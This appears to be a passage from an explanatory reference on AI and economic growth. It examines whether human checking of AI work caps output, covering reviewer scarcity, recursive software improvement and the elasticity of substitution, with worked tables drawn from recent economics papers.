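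Human checking would cap what AI labor can add only if the verifiable share fell at least as fast as AI labor grew. The table shows effective labor under three assumptions about that share, with m set at 0.5 and checking capacity held fixed. It excludes measurable work done by people.

| AI labor | Share stays constant | Share falls tenfold for each hundredfold rise in AI labor | Share falls as fast as AI labor grows |
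|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 1 |

The formal results are closest to the second column. As computing power increases without limit, AI becomes able to do every task cheaply, and the verifiable share approaches the proportion of tasks that people can afford to check. That proportion is normally above zero, so checked AI work keeps growing with computing power. Catalini and colleagues say in a later section that the growth of AI labor will force the verifiable share to zero, but they don't derive this and leave that section's formal treatment to a future version. Even a share that fell to zero would not cap checked AI work if it fell too slowly, as the third column shows.

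A loss of human experience is the most promising route to a cap within the model. Experience grows when people work or practice, and it fades at a rate d:

change in S = T_m + T_s − dS

As AI takes over measurable work, T_m falls and so does experience. But any regular practice keeps experience above zero, so people can still check tasks whose results appear quickly.

In the worst case, AI would do all the measurable work and nobody would practice, so experience would shrink at the rate d. If the times that tasks take to reveal their results are spread evenly, the verifiable share eventually shrinks at the same rate, and effective labor grows at the rate mg − d, where g is the growth rate of AI labor. If m is 0.5, AI labor grows by 30% a year and experience shrinks by 5% a year, effective labor would still grow by 10% a year.

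An economy is unlikely to keep producing more reliable work while its last experts lose their skills. This result probably arises because the formula makes AI labor too good a substitute for checking. Catalini and colleagues say they chose the formula because it is easy to work with.

Catalini and colleagues' verifiable share also leaves out the hours that checking takes. It counts kinds of tasks, so a task that someone can afford to check once still counts as checkable when AI does it a million times a day. They discuss this problem without including it in their model, and expect firms to end up checking only samples of AI work. If the model also required b hours of checking for each hour of AI work, checked AI work could never exceed T_v/b, and effective labor would have a strict cap for any given level of experience. The cap therefore depends on the assumption, which their model doesn't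 establish, that every unit of AI work needs some minimum amount of human time.

Growth in their model is not explosive, even though the model has no strict cap. Their equation for new knowledge includes human research time but no AI researchers, so more chips do not speed up research. If capital has a weight of 0.4 in production and m is 0.5, output is proportional to K^0.7 once AI does most of the measurable work. With technology improving by 1% a year, AI labor would roughly double long-run growth, from 1.7% to about 3.3% a year, which is a large effect but far short of explosive growth.

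### Why experienced reviewers may become scarcer

The simple reviewer model treats review hours as interchangeable, but a new graduate may not notice a mistake that an experienced engineer would catch at once. Catalini and colleagues give several reasons to expect a shortage of experienced reviewers.

Most people learn to judge work by doing it. If AI takes over the routine tasks that firms give beginners, fewer of them will become experts, which Catalini and colleagues call the "missing junior loop". In their model, experience eventually settles at (T_m + T_s)/d, where T_m is the share of time people spend on measurable work, T_s is the share they spend on separate practice, and d is the rate at which experience fades. If experience fades by 10% a year and people spend half their time on measurable work and none on practice, it settles at 5. If AI then reduces measurable work to a fifth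 of their time, experience falls toward 2, and each check costs two and a half times as much at the same wage. Half of this decline would take about seven years, so firms could automate a lot of junior work before they noticed a shortage of experts.

Some early evidence supports the first step. Catalini and colleagues cite a study by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors, which found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaces human work, while employment was stable or growing where AI mostly assists people. This fits the prediction that firms will hire fewer beginners, but it doesn't show that experienced reviewers have become scarcer.

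Firms may also have a reason to keep people doing work that AI could do. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper on how jobs bundle tasks, shows that when doing one task makes a worker better at related ones, automating only the first few may add little or no output. Workers keep doing some of the automatable tasks to stay good at the rest. This incentive would preserve some training, though it is probably weaker for beginners, who may leave for another employer before the firm benefits from training them.

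Experts may also train their own replacements, because each time a reviewer corrects an AI system, the correction becomes data that can help automate similar work. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse". A single expert cannot prevent it by refusing to take part, because another expert can sell similar knowledge. The effect on the cap is ambiguous because both R and b could fall. Automation may leave fewer experts, and an AI system that has learned from their corrections may need less checking.

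Expertise could also become too expensive. Suppose hourly pay rises with experience to the power of 1.5. A reviewer with four times as much experience needs a quarter of the time for each check but earns eight times as much per hour, so each check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues expect such experts to work mainly where mistakes have serious consequences and the law holds someone responsible, as in healthcare, finance and defense. Elsewhere, firms may release AI work unchecked.

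This argument is hard to reconcile with the missing junior loop, which depends on checking becoming more expensive. If pay follows that formula, a general loss of experience makes checking cheaper. Both arguments can hold only if the shortage itself raises reviewers' pay at every level of experience. That is plausible, but the model can't show it because it treats wages as given.

Catalini and colleagues also discuss remedies. AI could provide realistic simulations for beginners to practice in, better monitoring tools could let each expert check more work, and stricter liability would give firms a reason to spend more on checking. Simulated practice has a limit, though, because AI could presumably automate any task that a simulation reproduces perfectly. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Murray summarizes the advice to companies, which is to expand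 automation only as fast as they can trust it. If they did, the growth of AI labor would depend on the supply of trustworthy checking even where hardware was plentiful.

### How far higher pay could raise the cap

One reply is that a shortage of reviewers would raise their pay and draw more people into the job. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) helps explain why pay might rise. In its model, the quality of a product is the quality of all its tasks multiplied together, so one badly done task can ruin the rest, just as the failure of an O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

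Suppose a product involves ten tasks, and people do each with a quality of 90%. The product's overall quality is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If AI does nine of the tasks perfectly, overall quality rises to 90%, the quality of the one remaining human task. The worker also has more time for that task and might raise its quality to 99%. Any improvement in the task now adds about 2.6 times as much to overall quality as it did before. Gans and Goldfarb find that partial automation can raise workers' income because it makes the remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable. If checking is the last human task, firms would have good reason to pay more for it and to give their existing staff more time for it.

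The supply of potential reviewers is large but limited. Ide and Talamàs cite official figures showing that over 100 million people in the United States had cognitive or knowledge-based jobs in December 2024. Suppose one million of them review AI work, with the same burden of 0.1 as before, and the other 99 million do their own work. The reviewers can release 10 million worker-years of AI work, which brings effective labor to 109 million worker-years. If all 100 million became reviewers and there was enough hardware, they could release a billion worker-years of AI work. AI work would rise a hundredfold, but effective labor would rise only about ninefold, because the new reviewers would give up their old jobs.

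A ninefold increase could let output grow by 30% a year for more than eight years if knowledge work were the whole economy and equipment expanded at the same rate. Higher pay for reviewers could therefore contribute to a period of explosive growth, but it could not sustain one. Once everyone was reviewing, growth would again depend on population and on how fast the review burden fell.

If every worker moves into review, effective labor can rise to at most 1/b times its level without AI, where b is the review burden. The limit is 10 times for a burden of 0.1 and 100 times for a burden of 0.01, and a hundredfold increase is enough for about 18 years of growth at 30% a year. At a burden of 1, checking takes as long as doing the work, so moving workers into review adds no effective labor.

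The real gain would probably be smaller and slower. If the new reviewers took twice as long per check as the original million, effective labor would rise less than fivefold instead of ninefold. People also need time to change jobs. In its basic form, *GATE* assumes a planner can immediately move all human labor into tasks AI has not yet taken over, which weakens the bottleneck as much as possible. If people move slowly, the remaining human tasks hold back growth more.

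Higher pay also raises the cost of each check. In Catalini and colleagues' model, a firm can afford to check a task only if its results appear within time BS/w. Doubling the wage halves that time unless firms also double their checking budgets. Better pay would therefore attract reviewers but also make some long-running projects too expensive to check.

More hours of review may not mean more careful review either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI programming systems, points out that even a conscientious person can rationally choose to check superficially if the consequences of a missed mistake seem remote. It cites experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people engaged more in checking AI answers when checking was easier or the consequences of an error were more obvious. An employer who paid reviewers only by the hour could fill every review post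 and still release a lot of work that nobody had properly checked.

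## The case that growth can explode while people still check the work

Once human review is the limit, usable AI work grows only as fast as review hours rise and the time needed to review each piece falls. But that time may depend on how good the AI is. If AI systems help build better ones whose work takes less time to check, the same reviewers can approve more research, which improves the systems again. In principle, growth could then explode while a person still approves every piece of work.

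### When better software frees up its own reviewers

The 2026 policy paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes the usual loop in two steps. AI systems expand the research workforce, and that workforce builds better AI systems. Human review adds a step between them, because a larger AI workforce contributes only as much work as people can release.

The following derivation is this reference's own. It adds a review limit to the ideas equation. Let S be the quality of AI software, and suppose that each of H researchers checks and releases m(S) units of AI research work a year. Research effort is then H × m(S), and software improves at a speed of

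dS/dt ∝ (H × m(S))^λ × S^(1−β)

As before, λ measures how much extra effort helps at a given moment, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Now suppose that m = S^a. The exponent a describes how reviewers' productivity responds to better software, since each doubling of software quality multiplies what one person can release by 2^a. Substituting this gives

dS/dt ∝ H^λ × S^(1 + aλ − β)

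The percentage growth rate of software quality is therefore proportional to S^(aλ−β) when H is constant. If aλ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, and growth is hyperbolic even with a fixed number of researchers. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If aλ is smaller, progress slows unless the number of researchers grows.

When λ and β both equal 1, doubling software quality must more than double what one reviewer can release. The table shows how long successive doublings take in this case if the first takes a year.

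| One reviewer's output when software quality doubles | First doubling | Third doubling | Fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same (a = 0) | 1 year | 4 years | 16 years |
| Rises by 41% (a = 0.5) | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| Doubles (a = 1) | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Rises 2.8-fold (a = 1.5) | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months |

In the last row, all the doublings together take less than three and a half years, however many there are. If a were 1.05, just above the threshold, they would take about 29 years in total.

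Even below the threshold, growth can speed up substantially. If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, software quality eventually grows by 1% a year when a is zero, 2% when it is 0.5 and 10% when it is 0.9.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses a similar threshold as a reproduction number, like the one for an infectious disease. Improvement amplifies itself if a small gain in AI research ability produces enough further research to outweigh the growing difficulty of progress. The corresponding number in the derivation above is aλ/β. The threshold is not a particular level of intelligence, so a very capable system could fall short of it if its work remained slow to check.

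The loop stops if m has a ceiling. In the last row of the table, if no reviewer can ever release more than 100 times as much as at the start, reviewers reach that limit after about 2.7 years, when software is about 22 times better. The next three doublings take about four, nine and 18 months. A ceiling seems likely if a person has to read at least something about each unit. People could raise it by approving larger blocks of work at once, but only if they could judge a large block about as quickly as a small one.

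A fixed delay has a milder effect. If each piece of work has to wait six months for approval no matter how good the software gets, the growth rate can keep rising, but the equations no longer reach infinity at a finite date.

### How much easier checking would have to become

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses r for the returns to software research, λ/β. If AI has fully replaced human researchers, progress accelerates when r is above 1.

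The estimates of r they collect vary widely: about 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for software that recognizes images and 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems. These figures measure gains in efficiency, meaning the same result from less computing power. An estimate that also counts new abilities, and allows for limited computing power for experiments, puts r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

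When people check the work, the condition becomes a × r > 1. The table shows what reviewers would have to achieve at different values of r.

| Returns to software research (r) | One reviewer's output must rise by more than this factor when software quality doubles |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.4 |
| 3.6 | 1.2 |

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill count software as twice as good when the improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies, so a is 1 by definition if nobody has to check the work. At the central estimate of 1.2, growth can explode with human review only if a stays above 0.83. That means each doubling of software quality has to let a reviewer release at least 78% more work, which leaves little room for checking to lag behind.

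If the number of chips is fixed, an a above 1 helps only for a while, because reviewers' capacity would grow faster than the supply of AI work until they could check everything the chips produced. After that, progress would accelerate only if r itself were above 1. In the first two rows of the table, lasting acceleration therefore also requires more or better hardware.

Software can improve without getting easier to check. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it produces per unit of computing power. Greater efficiency is like adding more automated researchers, and enough copies of a weaker model can substitute for a stronger one. This substitution fails if a person has to spend time on every copy's work. An improvement in efficiency alone would then double the number of drafts, but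 the share of tasks that AI can do without people would stay at zero.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate a roughly 50% chance that software alone could sustain accelerating progress, leaving aside human bottlenecks and deliberate slowdowns. The chance must be lower if people check the work, unless checking gets easier nearly as fast as the software improves.

### Adding chips and the rest of the economy

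AI can also improve chips, and a richer economy can buy more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these effects in one growth model. The model has a technological loop, in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research and computing power. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

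With their estimates for the United States, the condition is

f_software + 5 f_hardware + 0.53 f_general + f_goods > 1

Each f is the share of human tasks that AI has taken over. The first three are for research on software, computer hardware and technology in general, and the last is for the production of goods and services.

The numbers are based on a 1% rise in effective AI labor. If AI does 10% of the tasks in hardware research, research effort there rises by about 0.1%. With returns to research of 5, chips eventually become 0.5% better. Software has returns of about 1, so the same level of automation makes software 0.1% better. General technology has returns of only 0.32, but better technology also raises output, which lets the economy invest in more equipment. If labor earns 60% of income, this added investment raises the figure to 0.32/0.6, or 0.53. In production, automating 10% of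 tasks raises output by 0.1% once investment has caught up.

Effective AI labor is the product of software quality, chip quality and the amount of hardware the economy can buy, so percentage gains in the three add together. With 10% automation everywhere, the initial 1% rise produces a further rise of about 0.75%, which produces another 0.57%, and the total rise eventually reaches about 4%. With 15% automation, the initial rise produces a further 1.13%, and each later rise is larger than the one before, so growth accelerates.

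The condition gives these thresholds:

| Where AI takes over tasks | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|
| All four areas equally | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Software research only | About 100% |

Automating general research alone could never be enough, since even complete automation contributes only 0.53.

The effects become much larger near the threshold. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the model, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report that automating 8% of tasks is enough to double long-run growth. They also report that automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in final production. The condition above implies a factor of five for production and about nine for general research.

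Most of the low thresholds depend on the returns to hardware research. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill point out that an estimate of about 5 includes physical inputs as well as human thought. If thinking accounts for 60% of those inputs, returns to thinking alone are about 3. Using 3 in the condition raises the threshold from 13% to 18% for all areas, and from 20% to 33% for hardware alone. They then adjust the returns of 3 up because better chips also let developers train more capable models, and down because easy improvements run out, and reach perhaps 4. They lower this estimate again because experts think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits, and conclude only that returns are probably well above 1.

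Davidson and colleagues warn that growth could take many decades to explode if the economy is only slightly past the threshold. Their working paper also simulates a stronger case, in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere. In that simulation, output becomes infinite within six years.

In that case, software contributes 1 to the sum in the condition, hardware contributes 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, general research contributes 0.53 × 0.05 = 0.03, and production contributes 0.05, for a total of 1.33. Without the 5% automation outside software, the total would be exactly 1. Hardware research accounts for three quarters of the margin above 1.

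### If checking is one of the tasks left to people

Davidson and colleagues count the tasks AI has taken over, without measuring how much of AI's work people have checked or how many hours the checking takes. Their thresholds therefore do not show that growth would explode if people had to check everything.

In the model, growth can be explosive even if people do all the checking. Suppose checking is part of software research in the six-year case. The other areas contribute 0.33, so AI needs to do only a little over two thirds of software research for the total to exceed 1. People could do the remaining work, nearly a third, including all the checking. If the total were only slightly above 1, though, explosive growth would take much longer than six years.

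This works because the model, like Catalini and colleagues' formula for effective labor, assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks, so more AI work always raises research effort. The table shows the effect if checking makes up 10% of research, AI does the other 90%, and each unit of AI work initially gets an hour of review. The last column shows research effort if every unit always needs the full hour and reviewers are already fully occupied.

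| AI work | Research effort in the model | Review time available per unit | Research effort if each unit needs an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 hour | 1 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 minutes | 1 |
| 100 | 63 | 36 seconds | 1 |
| 1,000 | 501 | 3.6 seconds | 1 |

In the last row, reviewers have less than four seconds for work that used to take them an hour, yet research effort has risen 500-fold. That might be realistic if AI work were far more reliable. If the work were no easier to judge than before, reviewers would be approving it almost unread. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their formula rules out bottlenecks from slow human tasks. In an extension of the model, fast enough automation of new tasks could offset those bottlenecks.

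The same accounting can also describe an economy where people really do check every unit, in another step that is this reference's own. Suppose that AI does all the work, that the number of reviewers is fixed, and that what each can release rises with effective computing power, meaning the product of software quality, chip quality and the amount of hardware. If a 1% rise in effective computing power lets each reviewer release a% more in every area, a takes the place of the four automation shares:

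(1 + 5 + 0.53 + 1) × a > 1

The threshold for a is again about 0.13, so each doubling of effective computing power must let a reviewer release only about 10% more work. The loop through software alone needs a 100% increase with returns of 1. The first requirement is lower because hardware research has high returns and extra output buys more chips.

This is the strongest form of the case for explosive growth with human checking, but it works only if more computing power makes AI work easier to check. Developers might do this by training larger models that make fewer mistakes, or by having models spend longer testing and explaining their work. If they used the extra chips only to run more copies, reviewers would receive more drafts but release no more of them. The condition for explosive growth would then no longer include the feedback loops through chips and the wider economy, only the one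 through software.

The improvement would also have to be fast. At the threshold, output would grow by 30% a year only if effective computing power rose about 3.6-fold a year. Current trends are faster. According to Davidson and colleagues, the stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and the computing power needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by about two thirds a year. Together, these trends raise effective computing power roughly tenfold a year. But much of that rise comes from companies increasing their spending on chips much faster than the economy grows, which cannot continue indefinitely unless growth itself speeds up.

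### A surge without a loop

Growth could also reach 30% for some years even if no loop closed. Economists distinguish a growth effect, which changes the rate of growth for a long time, from a level effect, which raises output once. A large enough level effect would look like explosive growth while output rose to its new level.

This is the third of Erdil and Besiroglu's arguments, and the only one that leaves people with essential work. They assume that AI makes its share of tasks so cheap that those tasks no longer limit output. People and other resources then move to the remaining tasks. If those make up a share u of all tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output is multiplied by

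(1/u)^(1/(1−σ))

With u at 10% and σ at 0.5, output rises 100-fold. For example, if nine of a job's ten equally long stages become instantaneous, the job takes a tenth of the time. If everyone who worked on those nine then moves to the last stage, that stage also goes ten times faster, making the whole job 100 times faster.

A 100-fold rise spread evenly over a decade would mean growth of 58% a year. If people kept 25% of tasks, the rise would be 16-fold, enough for about ten years of 30% growth. Growth would then fall back, because AI would have no more tasks to take over and the remaining ones would still need people.

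The work that remains could be checking. As the elasticity σ approaches zero, the formula gives a rise of 1/u, which is tenfold if checking makes up 10% of the work. This matches the limit for a review burden of 0.1 when every worker becomes a reviewer. A higher elasticity makes the rise larger because people can then spend less time checking each unit of AI work. Most of the difference between a tenfold and a 100-fold rise therefore depends on whether lighter checking is good enough.

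Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument weaker than their other two. The formula treats AI work as unlimited, but if AI could raise the input to each automated task only tenfold, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. They estimated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run perhaps 100 million human-equivalent workers, too few to have such an effect. They also had no good estimate of how many tasks people would keep. And the increase in output could take so long that growth never reached 30%.

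### What a surge might look like by 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, uses a more detailed model to illustrate how large a surge could be in the next few years. It describes three possible paths for the US economy without assigning them probabilities. In the table, "AI alone" means that AI does a task outright. In the other cases, AI makes a human worker more productive.

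| Scenario for 2030 | Tasks done with AI | Of these, AI alone | Output compared with no AI | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 50% | 1.6% higher | 2.4% |
| Substantial | 12% | 75% | 8.3% higher | 5.4% |
| Extreme | 30% | 90% | 32.4% higher | 15.4% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and more than doubles productivity on the tasks it affects. Growth reaches 15.4%, which is faster than in any year in the United States since the Second World War but only about half the threshold for explosive growth. The scenario also assumes that AI creates no new tasks for people. Unemployment among cognitive workers reaches 17.9%.

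Almost none of this growth comes from faster research. By 2030, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI. In the model, research receives a share of national output that does not depend on AI, so a third more output increases the research budget by about a third. The growth rate of ideas rises from 1.67% to 2.02% a year. If the larger budget lasted, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10% larger, but this would take decades.

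Korinek and colleagues note that their model omits some of the feedback between research and automation and cannot produce a singularity. They set the pace of AI progress in each scenario directly, so any effect of AI on its own development is built into the assumptions. They therefore say their estimate of the research effect is probably a lower bound. The extreme scenario shows that very fast growth does not require a research loop, but it leaves open whether such a loop would exist.

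The model also gives some idea of how much output would be lost by keeping people involved. Its closest equivalent to AI assistance that people check is the work that people do with AI's help. Suppose AI affected as many tasks as in the extreme scenario and raised productivity on each by the same amount, but always worked with a person. If workers could change jobs without delay, solving the model's equations gives output about 21% above the path without AI. If AI instead did 90% of those tasks alone, output would be about 43% above that path.

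Keeping people involved would therefore halve the gain, mainly because the economy could no longer replace their labor with capital. The remaining gain would still be very large for a few years. But this comparison holds the gain on each task fixed, so continued growth would require AI to spread to more tasks or each person to accomplish more with its help. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave out advances in robotics, which could let AI do physical work and prolong the surge.

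## Can more AI output make up for scarce human review?

Scarce human review could cap growth or merely slow it, depending on the elasticity of substitution between AI work and review, which measures how far extra AI work can make up for scarce review. The strict cap on usable AI work assumes an elasticity of zero, while the models of Catalini and colleagues and of Davidson and colleagues assume an elasticity of one. People who fully agree about what AI can do could still disagree about growth if they assume different elasticities.

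### A job that is 90% automated

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that if AI automated 90% of a job, everyone would do the other 10%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer spends hours reviewing routine documents and so has more time to understand a client's aims and test a strategy. But the remaining 10% could instead be checking the AI's work.

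Davidson and colleagues allow for bottlenecks of this kind in an extension of their model. If AI does a share f of the tasks and people do the rest, effective labor is

E = [f^(1/σ) × L_AI^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−f)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where L_AI is AI labor, L is human labor and σ is the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5, this simplifies to

E = 1 / (f²/L_AI + (1−f)²/L)

If f is 0.9 and there are nine units of AI labor and one of human labor, effective labor is 1/(0.09 + 0.01), or 10. Adding AI labor shrinks the first term in the brackets but leaves the second at 0.01, so effective labor can never exceed 100. The table compares three elasticities.

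| AI labor | Human time per hour of AI work | Effective labor, elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6.7 minutes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 90 | 40 seconds | 26 | 53 | 79 |
| 900 | 4 seconds | 27 | 92 | 631 |
| Unlimited | None | 27 | 100 | Unlimited |

At an elasticity of one, each tenfold rise in AI labor multiplies effective labor by about 8. At 0.5, the first tenfold rise multiplies it by about 5 and the second by less than 2, so most of the benefit comes early. Extra AI work still makes up for some of the missing review, since effective labor would stay at 10 if the elasticity were zero.

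The elasticity also determines how income is divided. If pay reflects what each input adds to output, reviewers earn 10% of the total in the first row. At an elasticity of one, they still earn 10% in the later rows, but at 0.5 their share rises to 53% in the second row and 92% in the third. Reviewers' pay may therefore indicate how short of review an economy is.

### How fast the human share must shrink

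These ceilings assume that people always do 10% of the tasks. Aghion and colleagues modeled an economy in which that share keeps falling. They started from Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of activities that improve slowly to take up a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper. Automation works against this tendency by moving tasks from people to machines. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, the economy can grow steadily, with income still divided between workers and the owners of machines. Growth could explode if AI completely automated the production of both goods and ideas.

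Davidson and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. The formula for effective labor indicates how fast that is. Once AI labor is plentiful, only the human tasks limit output, and

growth in effective labor = growth in human labor + x/(1−σ)

where x is the rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks. For effective labor to keep pace with AI labor, x must be at least (1−σ) times the difference between the growth rates of AI and human labor. At an elasticity of 0.5 and with a fixed number of people, the human share must fall 3.2-fold for every tenfold rise in AI labor. If it fell from 10% to 3.2% and then to 1%, the three rows of the table would give effective labor of 10, 88 and 841.

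An explosion can happen with slower automation than this, because effective labor doesn't have to fully keep pace with AI labor. If the human share falls by k% for each 1% rise in AI labor, effective labor eventually rises by k/(1−σ)%. That figure can replace the automation shares in the explosion condition for the case without bottlenecks. With an elasticity of 0.5 and feedback through software, chips and the wider economy, the human share would have to shrink by about 4.5% each time AI labor doubled. With feedback only through software, and returns to research of 1.2, it would have to shrink by 25%.

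Both requirements get harder to meet as growth accelerates, because AI labor doubles more often. The human share has to shrink faster each year, and it has to approach zero for growth to keep accelerating. If automation stopped with people doing 1% of tasks, effective labor could reach 10,000 times human labor. That would allow an enormous surge, but afterward growth would depend on people again.

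If a person must check every output, the human share can't reach zero. Reviewers can still get faster, but automating some of the checks helps more. If output is capped at 100, doubling the speed of every check raises the cap to 200. Automating half of the checking tasks raises it to 400, because people can spend twice as much time on the remaining checks and the automated ones no longer limit output. If a person must approve everything, an explosion would require reviewers to get faster without limit, at the pace set by the feedback loops.

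### What a century of machines suggests

The best evidence on these quantities comes from earlier automation. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat output as a set of tasks that people or machines can do. They put the elasticity of substitution between tasks well below one, so any task could be a weak link that limits total output. The estimates changed considerably over several drafts before the National Bureau of Economic Research issued the paper in November 2026.

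In the March 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in US private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They then consider what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines and people had kept improving at their actual rates. At least 87% of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. Machines would have become far better at a third of all tasks, but people would still have done the other two thirds, and those tasks would have limited output. The share of income going to capital, which was 42% in 2023, would have fallen almost to zero.

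This imaginary economy is comparable to one in which people keep doing all the checking. AI systems would produce more and better drafts each year, while the set of tasks that needed a person stayed the same. The exercise suggests that most of the benefit of better machines has come from using them for more kinds of work. It also shows why automation's contribution to growth is hard to determine. In the model, firms automate a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch brings no immediate gain. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps getting better at the task and a worker would not.

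The 87% figure relies on an unusual source, estimates by ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. Nobody has records of which tasks machines did in each decade, so Jones and Tonetti had the tool list 100 or more essential tasks for each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. They had considered hiring research assistants to search the literature instead. For private business, the average estimate rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

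These estimates are rough so far, though historians could check them task by task. ChatGPT's prompt for the car industry includes an instruction to consider the fraction of farms that had automated a task, which looks like a leftover from the agriculture prompt. Jones and Tonetti plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. The variation matters because if the true automation rate were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum advantage of machines over people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The draft gives no figure for lost growth in that case.

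The direction of the result seems more secure than its size, which also depends on the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. With 0.1, the loss from freezing automation is at least 57% of productivity growth, and with 0.5 it is 134%, so productivity would have fallen. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts automation's contribution to past growth at around half.

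### Why economists think the elasticity is low

Jones and Tonetti give two reasons for choosing 0.3. The first is a large literature on how easily firms substitute capital for labor. Sebastian Gechert and co-authors reviewed many of these studies and arrived at an average of 0.3, while Alwyn Young found 0.4 to 0.5, and Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval found 0.5 to 0.7. These figures should be upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, because firms substitute capital for labor partly by reassigning tasks from workers to machines. Substitution would be harder if the division of tasks were fixed.

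The second reason is the history of spending on computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, businesses would have devoted a growing share of their spending to it as it got cheaper. Computers' share of income in US private business did rise in the late 1990s, from about 3.7% to 4.3%, but it has since fallen to 3.0%. The economy now pays a smaller share of its income for vastly more computing, as one would expect with an elasticity of substitution below one.

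Neither kind of evidence concerns review directly. We can't infer much from the elasticity between trucks and drivers about what happens when an engineer has 40 seconds instead of seven minutes to check an hour of an AI system's work. Limited review could cover growing output more easily than most human work can, since an auditor can learn a lot about ten thousand similar invoices from a sample of a hundred. But it could also be harder in cases like an aircraft's control system, where checking a sample of the code could miss a dangerous error in the rest. The elasticity for review probably varies a lot between fields, so a single figure for the whole economy could be misleading in either direction.

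Still, the evidence counts against assuming an elasticity of one without further argument. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Deciding whether to believe the answer is a similar task. Faster machines have so far made such decisions more valuable without making them unnecessary.

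### How slowly the weak links might give way

Low elasticities make the gains from partial automation surprisingly small. Suppose AI became infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of national income, and nothing else changed. Output would rise by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, so with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only 2%. Jones and Tonetti estimate that all the work people do at computers accounts for a third of national income. With an elasticity of 0.3, doing all of that work perfectly and without limit would raise output by about 19%.

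That last figure applies if the displaced workers stay idle. If they moved into the remaining jobs and did them equally well, they would double the labor available there, and the same model would give a rise of about 48%. Retraining would take years, and some people would never be good at the new work, so the real effect would probably lie between the two figures. Both are small for an economy with unlimited cognitive labor.

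Larger effects require AI to take over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti simulate this with a loop in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Whether growth explodes depends on a number they call Φ, which is roughly

Φ ≈ (p + x/(1−σ)) / g

Here, p is how fast people improve at their own tasks, x is the automation rate, and g is the initial growth rate of total output. Jones and Tonetti set p at 0.5% a year and g at 3%. Growth eventually explodes if Φ is above 1. A lower elasticity reduces Φ because each newly automated task then adds less to output.

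The March draft contains two scenarios. One continues the past pattern of automation in private business. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Past pattern continues | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' advantage over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Initial automation rate | 1.7% a year | 4% a year |
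| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Initial growth in income per person | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Almost 10% by 2040 |
| Infinite income in the equations | Not without full automation | Before 2060 |

In the first version, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth. Growth eventually approaches 19% a year, but probably not within the lifetime of anyone alive today. In the second version, income becomes infinite about 40 years after the start, whereas a simple formula that leaves out the delay from weak links gives 23 years.

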